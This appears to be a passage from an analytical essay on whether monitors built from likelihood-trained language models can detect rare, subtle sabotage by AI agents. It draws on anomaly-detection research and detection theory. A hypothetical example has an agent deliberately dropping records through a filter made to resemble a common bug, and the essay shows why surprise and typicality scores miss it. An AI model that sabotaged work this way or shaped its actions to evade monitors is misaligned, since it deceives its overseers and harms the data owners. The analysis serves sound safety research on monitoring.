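# Can Likelihood-Trained Monitors Catch Rare, Subtle Sabotage by AI Agents?

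## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, editing files or calling other software. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. A transcript is the record of one session, including the messages, the actions, their results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. *MALT* (2025), a collection from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, and 4,426 of them include written reasoning. In one transcript, the agent had to make a model-training script run faster, but it skipped the training and linked in the original model as the finished product.

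A monitor is any system that reads a transcript and gives it a suspicion score. *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, separates monitoring, which happens while a system is in operation, from auditing a model before release and investigating an incident afterwards. There is too much material for people to read, so developers often use a second language model as the monitor. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of records of internal coding work in five months.

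According to one argument, likelihood-trained monitors have a structural weakness. Language models learn by predicting text, and they learn best what text is usually like. Subtle sabotage is deliberate harm to a task or its owner, done through actions chosen to look like ordinary work. It is also rare, so on this view it is the misbehaviour that a monitor built from a language model should be worst at catching.

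### How next-token training works

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, given the text "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Adding "all" to the text changes the probabilities, raising that of "the" to 0.77.

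The training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. Suppose the text continues "all the fish" and the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.50 (an invented figure). The loss for "fish" is then −log 0.50.

| Actual next token | Probability from the model | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.821 |
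| the | 0.77 | 0.261 |
| fish | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The three losses add up to 1.775, which is also the negative log of the probability of the whole phrase (0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50, or about 0.17). The average per token is 0.592. In general, for a text of T tokens,

average loss = −(1/T) × the sum over t of log p(token t | all earlier tokens).

Training consists of small adjustments to the model's internal weights, each of which lowers this average over a batch of text. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, adds that the model gets the real preceding text at every position, whatever it would have guessed itself. Lowering the loss is the same as raising the log-likelihood of the training data, hence the term "likelihood-trained". The average loss on a new text, computed after training, is that text's surprise score. If the example phrase had ended in a word to which the model gave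 a probability of 0.001, its score would have risen from 0.592 to 2.66. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average. It is 1.8 for the first ending and about 14 for the second.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If "all" follows the phrase 44 times in 100, the best probability is 0.44. But the same proportional error raises the loss much less for a rare word than for a common one. Suppose a word follows some phrase once in a thousand times, and the model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. This tenfold underestimate adds only 0.0014 to the average loss at that position. The same underestimate for a word that follows half the time adds 0.83, nearly 600 times as much. Per example, training therefore pushes the model much harder to get common things right than rare ones.

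### Three different monitors

People use "likelihood-trained monitor" for at least three things, and the argument does not apply to them in the same way.

One kind of monitor uses a model's surprise score as the alarm. An operator runs each transcript through the model without asking it a question, computes the score as the average negative log-probability, and flags the transcripts with the highest scores. This is an old idea in anomaly detection, the search for cases that depart from a normal pattern. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) gives the intuition that normal samples should get higher likelihoods than abnormal ones, but adds that models that predict a sample piece by piece often fail to behave this way.

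A prompted judge, by contrast, is a general language model that an operator asks whether the transcript shows misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such judges, prints its prompts. The plainest gives the model the role of a "rigorous safety auditor and behavioral judge", supplies the task and the response under review, and specifies a fixed answer format with a true-or-false field for misbehaviour. A longer version also requires the misbehaviour's category and severity, with quotations as evidence, and another includes a few labelled examples before the case to be judged. To get a graded score, the operator can ask for a number or use the probability that the model assigns to the word "true".

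That probability still comes from next-token prediction, but the model has had further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this training into three parts. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on a collection of instructions and good responses, and mostly teaches the model to follow requests and keep to a format. Preference tuning moves the model towards responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In Lambert's example of a model without this training, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, and then with unrelated text about online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A base model given a transcript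 would likewise probably write more transcript. Any ability a prompted judge has to weigh evidence and give a verdict comes partly from the three later stages, and the last two do not reward matching typical text.

The remaining kind is a classifier trained by maximum likelihood on labels, which is one type of specialised detector. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this was the standard way to do almost any language task before prompting arrived around 2019. Someone collects transcripts, labels each one "sabotage" or "honest", and trains a model to predict the label. The loss is again the negative log of the probability given to the right answer. For a transcript labelled "sabotage", the loss is 1.61 if the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. But training now raises the likelihood of the label, and the objective does not include the probability of the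 transcript's text.

The surprise score depends on p(transcript), while the judge and the classifier output something like p(verdict | transcript). Much confusion about "likelihood" in this debate comes from conflating the two.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Next-token training rewards a model for matching typical text.
2. The model's probabilities therefore track how typical something is, and the model represents rare behaviour poorly.
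3. When the model serves as a monitor, its verdicts inherit this weakness.
4. Subtle sabotage is rare, and it looks typical.

Therefore such monitors will miss subtle sabotage.

The reasoning behind the first three premises predates the worry about agents. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that to understand a language model, one should look at the problem it was trained to solve. They predicted that training on next-word prediction would affect performance even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model got 51% right when the correct answer was a high-probability sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although the decoding rule was identical. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places than with a shift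 of 2, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer in internet text.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). In a cipher, only one answer fits the input, so the first factor should determine the answer by itself. But a model estimates that factor imperfectly, so several answers remain plausible, and the second factor, how common the output is in general, determines which one the model chooses.

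A prompted judge takes a transcript as input and outputs a verdict. If the verdict is usually "no misbehaviour", the theory predicts that the judge will lean towards it in doubtful cases. But McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the output, and that where input probability did matter, familiar inputs made the task easier. Sabotage that reads like ordinary code is a familiar input. Their results therefore give some support to the idea that a judge leans towards the common answer, but little to the idea that it cannot process sabotage because the sabotage looks normal.

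They claimed only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and explicitly declined to say that models cannot do them. Their experiments covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They left instruction tuning out of the analysis, conjecturing that next-word prediction does more to shape a model because it is the much longer phase, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was not yet a factor. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) restates the general idea and describes it as borne out across a range of models and tasks. *CausalNTP* (2026) goes further and traces failures to the next-token objective itself, including a transformer that gets a maths problem wrong when an irrelevant sentence or a false hint is added. It also proposes, as what it calls a hypothesis, that the same deficiency is an important source of bias, hallucination and unfaithful reasoning.

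There is a more direct hint in favour of premise 2, that models represent rare behaviour poorly. Jurafsky and Martin report that filtering toxic material out of the training data leads models to write somewhat less toxic text but also makes them worse at detecting toxicity. A model can evidently be poor at detecting something that was rare in its training data. This finding doesn't show whether sabotage is rare in the training data of today's models.

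Whether premise 3 holds depends on which of the three monitors is used. For a surprise score, it is true by construction, because the verdict is the model's probability for the text. For a classifier trained on labels, it could hold only indirectly, because a classifier that starts from a pretrained language model may lack the internal features needed to distinguish a rare behaviour. For a prompted judge, it is an empirical claim, and experiments on ciphers cannot show whether it holds.

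### Ten sessions in a hundred thousand

Suppose a company uses AI agents to maintain a data pipeline, software that collects customer records from several sources, cleans them and loads them into one table. In 99,990 of 100,000 sessions, the agent works honestly, though sometimes carelessly. In the other 10, it deliberately drops valid records by writing code that resembles a common bug, such as a filter that is slightly too strict. Honest agents sometimes write the same bug by mistake.

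Premise 4 combines two difficulties, which the pipeline example helps to separate. The first is that sabotage is rare. Its base rate in the example, the share of all sessions that are sabotage, is 0.01%. Even if the ten agents had deleted the entire table and left a taunting message, a developer would have very few real cases to learn from, and the monitor would have to pick them out of a huge number of harmless sessions, some of them strange for innocent reasons. The second difficulty is that the sabotage looks typical. A too-strict filter written on purpose can match one written by accident character for character, so this would be a problem even if half of all sessions were sabotage. More training data on sabotage might ease the first difficulty, but it can help with the second only if the transcript contains some trace of the difference between sabotage and accident.

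Behaviour that is rare in the world does not necessarily have low probability as text. The sabotaged filter is a rare act, but its text is the same as that of a common bug, and a model trained on a lot of buggy code may assign it a fairly high probability. Descriptions of misconduct can also be more common than misconduct itself, because people write about what is noteworthy, a tendency linguists call reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models*, a 2022 study of how models distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, notes that text over-represents unlikely events and under-represents likely ones, so how often something appears in writing is a poor guide to how often it happens. For example, few people record that a pipeline ran normally, but an employee who corrupts the company's data may be the subject of a news story, a court judgment and a conference talk. Premise 2 goes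 from "training favours the typical" to "the model represents rare behaviour poorly". That step requires the behaviour to be rare in the training text, which does not follow from its being rare among agents.

Monitors are usually measured by their recall, false-positive rate and precision. In the pipeline, the monitor gives each of the 100,000 transcripts a score, and the operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Recall is the share of the ten sabotaged sessions that the monitor flags, so it is 70% if seven are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of the 99,990 honest sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are actually sabotaged. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false-positive rate but never lower them, so either figure means little without the other. Precision also depends on the base rate, and can be poor even when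 recall is very high and the false-positive rate is very low.

AUROC measures a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged session scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The pipeline has 999,900 such pairs, but they all involve the same ten sabotaged sessions, so a single well-hidden case can change the AUROC noticeably.

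METR evaluates its own monitors by AUROC and by recall at a fixed 5% false-positive rate. Its test material differs greatly from the pipeline on both difficulties in premise 4. Of the 2,690 transcripts that people reviewed by hand, 1,676 (about 62%) show one of the behaviours of interest. METR also warns that the examples it produced by instructing a model to misbehave are often obvious. It considers strong results on the collection neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real-world risks.

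## Why improbable does not mean suspicious

Flagging sessions with high surprise scores works only if harmful sessions are the improbable ones, an assumption that the four premises leave out. Anomaly-detection researchers have examined this assumption closely, mostly on images, and it fails in ways that a better model would only partly fix.

The method goes back at least to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop wanted industrial users to know when they could rely on a neural network, and he considered inputs unlike the training data an important source of error. He modeled the training inputs, estimated how probable each new input was, and treated anything below a threshold as novel. An operator might set the threshold so that 95% of normal data passes. This approach is attractive for detecting sabotage because it doesn't require anyone to describe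 an anomaly in advance, and developers have few real cases to draw on. However, Le Lan and Dinh point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020) that Bishop's rule implicitly compares normal data with a background spread evenly over all possible inputs. For transcripts, that background would be random strings of characters. Almost any language model can tell a session record from random characters, but sabotage that resembles a common bug looks no more like random characters than honest code does.

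### House numbers that scored better than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They studied deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn to assign probabilities to images and can produce new ones. They trained one such model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score photographs of house numbers from SVHN, which were not in its training data. They also trained a model on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST).

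The measure, bits per dimension, is the surprise score in base-2 logarithms, averaged over the image's colour values. A lower figure means the model assigns the image a higher probability.

| Model trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held-out images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
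| CIFAR-10 | Images of one flat colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, held-out images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per colour value between held-out photographs and house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. An alarm for improbable images would have flagged the photographs and missed the house numbers. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC of 0.16 for this kind of alarm with a different model, which means that the model rated the house number as more probable than the CIFAR-10 photograph in 84% of pairs.

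Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several easy explanations. The whole distribution of house-number scores was shifted, so a few extreme images were not distorting the average. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it, and averaging five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. It also appeared in two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which is close in design to a language model because it predicts an image one value at a time from the values before it.

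The effect did not appear in reverse. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, as one would hope. The proposed explanation is that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average colours but less variation around them. An approximate formula derived for a simplified version of Glow gives the less varied collection the higher likelihood, whatever the model's weights. Greying an image could also raise its likelihood.

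### Why simple data score well

A more general explanation comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a source other than the training data). Let Q be the source of the incoming data, q(x) the probability that Q produces x, and p(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The average log-likelihood of data from Q is the sum over x of q(x) log p(x). Since log p(x) = log q(x) − log [q(x)/p(x)], this splits into two parts:

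average log p(x) = −KL(Q‖model) − entropy(Q).

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [q(x)/p(x)]. It measures how badly the model describes Q, and it is zero only if the model matches Q exactly. The second part, entropy, measures how varied Q's data are. It equals the average surprise under a perfect model of Q. A surprise score adds the two parts together, although only the divergence relates to unfamiliarity.

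Suppose the model perfectly matches P, the source of normal data. The divergence for normal data is then zero, so normal data score −entropy(P) on average. Data from another source Q score higher on average whenever KL(Q‖P) + entropy(Q) is less than entropy(P). Foreign data can therefore look more normal than normal data, even when the model is perfect, if they are simple enough.

A biased coin shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, that a normal record consists of 1,000 independent flips, and that the model knows all this exactly. A record with 900 heads and 100 tails has a log-probability of

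900 × ln 0.9 + 100 × ln 0.1 = −94.8 − 230.3 = −325.1 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. A record of 1,000 heads has a log-probability of 1,000 × ln 0.9 = −105.4 nats. It is the most probable record there is, and a monitor that flags improbable records will never flag it. Yet the coin produces it about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. Anyone who saw it would suspect a two-headed coin.

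Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show that such failures can affect individual items as well as averages. If the gap between the two average scores is large compared with the spread of individual scores, nearly every foreign item outscores nearly every normal one. This matches the shifted distribution of house-number scores. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) adds further support. In its experiments, which covered 12 image collections and two kinds of model, likelihood fell as images became more complex. Still, nobody has divided the house-number result into its two parts, because entropy is very hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left that measurement for later work.

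### Checking for a typical score instead

A monitor could flag both records that are much more surprising than normal and records that are much less surprising. For the coin, all heads is 9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁹⁵, times as probable as any particular record with 900 heads. But there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ such records, so together they are far more probable than all heads. About 95% of the time, the coin gives between 81 and 119 tails, and these records score within about 42 nats of the average, −325. Outcomes like these make up the typical set, the outcomes that have close to average surprise and together hold nearly all the probability. All heads scores 220 nats above the average, which is more than ten standard deviations, so it lies outside the typical set and the monitor would flag it.

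*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a test. The test averages the surprise of a batch of images and measures how far that is from the average on the training data. The threshold is based on how much the batch average varies by chance across many batches of held-out normal images. With the CIFAR-10 model and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten.

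Batches are a problem for monitoring agents, though. In the pipeline example, ten sessions in 100,000 are sabotaged, so nearly every batch of ten that contains a sabotaged session also contains nine honest ones. Batches would help only if the operator could group together sessions that were likely to be sabotaged, for instance because they came from one faulty agent. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) notes that performance generally falls noticeably as batches shrink to one item, and that practical use needs a decision on each item. When Wang and colleagues tested single images, the two-sided check raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.16 to 0.69 but lowered it for celebrity faces from 0.88 to 0.77. Most of the faces were too improbable, and the one-sided test was already catching those.

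A worse problem is that data unlike the training data can still have a typical score. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces and tested it on CIFAR-10, the scores for the two datasets peaked at almost the same value, and their test could not separate them at any useful false-positive rate. The test also failed with a PixelCNN trained on clothing, where it flagged 1% of batches of 25 letter images from NotMNIST and 5% of batches of 25 clothing images.

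Suppose a record of the coin's flips has 100 tails followed by 900 heads. Its log-probability is −325.1 nats, the same as for any other record with 100 tails, because the model multiplies the same thousand numbers in a different order. The score is exactly typical, but no one would believe that the record came from independent flips. Now suppose a forger draws the number of tails from the real coin's distribution but always writes the tails first. The table compares this forger with three other sources, all scored by the perfect model of the 90% coin.

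| Source of the record | Divergence from model (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real coin | 0 | 325.1 | −325.1 |
| A fair coin | 510.8 | 693.1 | −1,204.0 |
| A two-headed coin | 105.4 | 0 | −105.4 |
| The forger | 321.4 | 3.7 | −325.1 |

A surprise score catches the fair coin, and a typicality test also catches the two-headed coin. Neither catches the forger. The forger's records are further from the model than the two-headed coin's, but their large divergence and small entropy add up to the normal average score. Larger batches would not help, because the forger's scores have exactly the same distribution as honest scores, so any test that uses only the score has an AUROC of 0.5.

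The forger is an instance of a theorem in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021). Under very mild conditions, for any single number computed from a record, there is a foreign source whose records that number detects no better than guessing would, even if the model of normal data is perfect. The paper also questions what is special about the typical set. Replacing the tails-first record in that set with the all-heads record gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. Size and probability alone therefore give no reason to accept the first record and reject the second.

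Other statistics can catch the forger. Wang and colleagues give an example of a repeating sequence that passes a typicality test, and propose a test that would detect it. For each value in an image, they take the difference between the actual value and the model's prediction, then check whether these differences are correlated with one another, which they should not be for normal data. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the AUROC was 0.83 for house numbers and 0.97 for faces. But this test checks for only one kind of pattern, and by Zhang and colleagues' theorem it must miss some anomalies too. Choosing a good statistic requires some idea of what the anomaly does. The tails-first record is suspicious because a person can easily think of another way it might have come about, such as someone filling in the results by hand. A surprise score does not take that alternative into account, which is why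 much later work uses likelihood ratios.

### Describing the same data differently

Le Lan and Dinh raise a different objection. Image models like those Nalisnick and colleagues studied mostly produce probability densities (probability per unit of volume), and volume depends on how the data are represented.

Suppose jobs take between 1 and 100 seconds, with every duration equally likely. A 2-second job and a 50-second job then have the same probability density. If we instead record each job's speed, in jobs per second, we lose no information, because either number can be computed from the other. But the slow jobs now fall within a narrow range of speeds, while the fast ones spread over a wide range, so the 50-second job has 625 times the density of the 2-second job. A monitor that flags low densities would start flagging fast jobs, although the jobs themselves haven't changed.

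In general, if f is the change of description, the new density at a point is the old density divided by the factor by which f stretches the space there. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector's results should not depend on the choice of description, but they prove that the results can depend on it completely. Under mild conditions, for almost any ranking of the data, some reversible re-description gives densities in that order. Another makes all densities equal, so that a typicality test accepts everything. A re-description can also swap the densities of a normal and an anomalous point without changing the overall distribution. Camera settings, file formats and image resizing are all choices of description that people made for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection.

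Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that the theorem does not hold as stated for text. A sequence of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and renaming the tokens one for one does not change that probability. They argue that a similar problem remains because someone has to decide which things count as the same and which as different, for example when choosing how to split text into tokens or which language to write in.

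This matters in ordinary agent transcripts. If a logging tool adds a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal characters to each session, the identifier adds 32 × ln 16, or about 89 nats, to the total surprise, even under a perfect model. That is more than the entire normal range of scores in the coin example, and it is unrelated to what the agent did. Splitting the text into more tokens lowers the average surprise per token even if the total stays the same.

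Variation in wording can also make the text of a common behaviour improbable. Suppose that 60% of honest sessions include a check on the number of rows loaded, and that agents write this check in a thousand equally common ways. Each version then has a probability of 0.06%. If 1% of sessions skip the check and always leave the same short comment in its place, that comment has a probability of 1%. The omission is 60 times rarer than the check, but its text is about 17 times more probable than any one version of the check. Because a model of text spreads its probability over all the ways of writing the same thing, an operator who wants to know how rare a behaviour is would first have to group together the texts that amount to that behaviour.

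### Is the model at fault?

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, think the method is sound for cases like the house numbers and the models are wrong. They argue that the true source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, however many photographs one drew from it. The true probability of a house number would then be zero, and a perfect model would give it infinite surprise. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the two kinds of image do not overlap, the divergence under a perfect model is infinite and outweighs any difference in entropy. Real models give house numbers finite and even favourable scores, so poor fit may well be part of the explanation.

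Zhang and colleagues use a small calculation to explain how a model can be so wrong about house numbers when it never generates them. They assume a million possible photographs, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible house-number images whose true probability is zero. A model wrongly moves 1% of the probability from the photographs to the house numbers, spread evenly. Each photograph now has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each house number has one in a million, so the model rates every house number as more probable than any photograph. Yet the average surprise on real photographs rises by only 0.01 nats. With 100 possible house-number images, an error of 0.01% is enough, the average surprise rises by 0.0001 nats, and the model produces a house number once in 10,000 attempts. Correcting such an error would barely improve the likelihood that training maximizes.

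Other evidence also suggests that model design matters. Many generative models, including Glow, reshape a simple starting distribution, usually one with a single peak, into images. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) trained models on two kinds of clothing. When they gave Glow a starting distribution with one peak for each kind, its average surprise on handwritten digits rose from about 1,372 to 2,680 nats. Zhang and colleagues also cite a result in which replacing one type of network layer made Glow fit its training data less well but detect foreign images better.

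*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain the failure by showing that density can be very high in a region so thin that it holds almost no probability. Simple images vary in fewer independent ways than complex ones, so they lie in a thinner region. For example, a model might put 99.9% of its probability on a flat square sheet and 0.1% on a separate thread as long as the sheet is wide. If the sheet and the thread are both a ten-thousandth as thick as the sheet is wide, the density on the thread is about ten times higher than on the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread.

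Their detector estimates the number of independent directions in which an image can vary under the model. It flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but the number of directions is small. With a model of the same general type as Glow, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for house numbers and from 0.391 to 0.655 for celebrity faces. So the model contained the information needed to recognise house numbers, but the likelihood alone did not reveal it.

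Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the main cause, because their models also give higher likelihoods to foreign images than to images the models generated themselves. That evidence seems weaker than they suggest, because the faulty model in Zhang and colleagues' calculation does the same. Nearly everything that model generates is a photograph, and it gives each photograph a lower likelihood than each house number. The two papers largely agree that the models put high density but very little total probability on foreign images. They disagree mainly on whether to call this an error in the model or a limitation of density as a score. Wang and colleagues found that even a simple bell-curve model fails on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.02, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement, since such a model also fits photographs badly.

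For subtle sabotage, the disagreement depends on the assumption that normal and foreign data never overlap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be tested. Le Lan and Dinh doubt it even for images, because the slightest random noise in the pixels would make the two sources overlap. It is false in the pipeline example, since honest agents sometimes write the same too-strict filter by mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can be perfect when the two sources overlap, and they found that a better model can then be a worse detector. They treated one Glow model as the true source of normal images and trained a second on 40,000 of its samples. The copy fitted those images less well than the original (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but was better at detecting celebrity faces (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

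Poor fit is therefore a good explanation for failures to catch acts that honest agents never commit, such as deleting the whole table and leaving a taunting message. Better models of normal sessions should help catch these acts, although a low average loss wouldn't guarantee it. But when honest agents sometimes commit the same act by accident, even a perfect model would correctly assign the sabotage a non-negligible probability.

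Using a classifier's confidence in place of a likelihood doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that rely on the uncertainty or internal features of a classifier trained only on normal categories. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can be confident and wrong about a picture from outside its training data, because it never learned what such pictures look like. Li, Lu and colleagues see no simple fix.

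### Long honest sessions and tidy sabotage

The experiments above used images, but the entropy decomposition holds just as well for text, and honest agent sessions differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose that an operator has a perfect model of honest sessions in the pipeline. A routine load takes 2,000 tokens with an average surprise of 0.3 nats. In another honest session, the agent finds a damaged file, tries several tools, gets error messages it has not seen before and writes a one-off repair script. Its average is 0.9 nats. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

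In a third session, a routine load, the agent deliberately makes the filter too strict. The model gives the usual comparison sign a probability of 0.90 and the stricter one 0.03, so choosing the stricter sign adds ln 30, or 3.4 nats, to the session's total surprise. Over 2,000 tokens, this raises the average from 0.300 to 0.302 nats per token. A surprise score is therefore much higher for the honest repair than for the sabotage. A typicality test passes the sabotage because its score is almost identical to that of a routine load.

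Unlikely tokens are common in honest work, in file names, numbers, unusual comments and the agent's own small mistakes. If the operator scored tokens one at a time, the 3.4 nats would not be lost in an average, but the monitor would also flag many honest tokens. If one honest token in fifty has a probability of 0.03 or less, a routine session contains forty of them, and the stricter filter would be one of forty-one flagged tokens.

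Each session could be compared only with others on the same task, so the repair with other repairs and the load with other loads. This would remove some of the difference in entropy and reduce false alarms from difficult but honest work. It would do much less to raise the rank of the sabotaged load, because routine loads also vary by more than 0.002 nats per token, and some honest ones contain the same filter.

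## What the best possible detector needs to know

Suppose we suspect that somebody wrote the record of 100 tails followed by 900 heads by hand. The likelihood ratio for this suspicion is the probability of the record if it was forged divided by its probability if the coin was really flipped. Assume the forger gets 100 tails as often as the real coin does but always writes the tails first. The coin can produce 100 tails and 900 heads in about 6 × 10¹³⁹ equally likely orders, so this record is about 6 × 10¹³⁹ times as probable under forgery as under honest flipping. But calculating the ratio requires a model of the forger as well as one of the coin. If the modeled forger always put the tails last, the same record would get a ratio of zero.

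### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Let p₀(x) be the probability that an honest session produces transcript x, let p₁(x) be the probability that a sabotaged session does, and let L(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x). In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no score detects sabotage better than L when p₀ and p₁ are both known. *Hypothesis Testing* (Mao, 2022) states their lemma for a detector that flags every transcript with L above some threshold c, none with L below c, and a random share of those with L exactly c. The operator can set the threshold and the share to give any false-positive rate. No other detector with that false-positive rate, or a lower one, has higher recall.

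Flagging a transcript x adds p₀(x) to the false-positive rate and p₁(x) to recall, so an operator with a limit on false positives should start with the transcripts where p₁(x)/p₀(x) is highest. To prove this, let a(x) be the probability that the ratio test flags x, and b(x) the probability that another test does. Where p₁ is greater than c·p₀, a is 1 and cannot be less than b. Where p₁ is smaller, a is 0 and cannot be more than b. The product (a − b)(p₁ − c·p₀) is therefore never negative. Summing it over all transcripts shows that the ratio test's recall minus the other test's is at least c times the same difference in false-positive rates, which is zero or more if the other test's false-positive rate is no higher than the ratio test's.

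Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give the Bayesian version. If a share β of all sessions is sabotage, then

P(sabotage | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − β)/(β × L(x))).

This probability rises with L(x), so ranking transcripts by either one gives the same order. The base rate β changes the probabilities but not the order. A classifier trained on labelled transcripts estimates the probability directly, so a detector need not compute p₀ and p₁ separately.

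### What a surprise score assumes

A surprise score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio in which p₁ is the same for every transcript. This constant p₁ is the evenly spread background in Bishop's rule. The surprise score is therefore the best possible detector of sabotage that is equally likely to take any form, including gibberish, but subtle sabotage is more likely to take some forms than others.

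Zhang and Wischik still think it reasonable to use low probability to find outliers, meaning points in the thinly populated parts of a distribution. They object to using it to decide whether a point came from another source, because that source may produce points that are not outliers.

Suppose that 94% of honest sessions in the pipeline are routine loads with the usual filter, 1% are routine loads with the stricter filter, and 5% are one-off repairs, each with its own script. Sabotaged sessions always use the stricter filter, so its likelihood ratio is 100. An operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1% should flag every session that uses the stricter filter, which will catch all the sabotage. If the operator flagged the most surprising sessions instead, the same false-positive rate would be used up on the strangest fifth of the repairs, and no sabotage would be caught.

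Now suppose that 30% of honest sessions use the stricter filter, because many of the company's data sources call for it. The ratio falls to 3.3. Flagging every session with the filter still catches all the sabotage, but the false-positive rate is 30%. To keep that rate at 1%, the operator can flag only one in thirty of these sessions, chosen at random because nothing in their transcripts makes one more suspicious than another. Recall is then 3.3%, and by the lemma no detector that reads the same transcripts can do better.

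### When sabotage could take several forms

The lemma assumes a single known distribution for sabotage, but a real operator faces many possible kinds. Suppose a saboteur might either use the stricter filter or skip the check for duplicate records, and that honest agents do each of these 1% of the time, never both together. An operator with a budget of 1% could flag every use of the stricter filter, which catches all sabotage of that kind and none of the other, or flag half the cases of each, which catches half of each kind of sabotage. The better choice depends on how common the operator thinks each kind is.

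Statisticians call a test uniformly most powerful if it has the highest recall against every alternative. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, give an example in which honest measurements follow a bell curve and the alternative shifts the curve upwards by an unknown amount. Such a test exists here because a higher measurement is stronger evidence of a shift, whatever the shift's size. Sabotage has no such natural order. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about anomaly detection in general: a guarantee that holds uniformly over all cases may be impossible, although weaker guarantees are often available under assumptions about the data.

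### A limit on every detector

The total variation distance between honest and sabotaged sessions is the largest difference, over all possible sets of transcripts, between a set's probability under sabotage and its probability under honest work. A detector picks out one such set, the transcripts it flags. Its recall is that set's probability under sabotage, and its false-positive rate is the set's probability under honest work. Therefore

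recall − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

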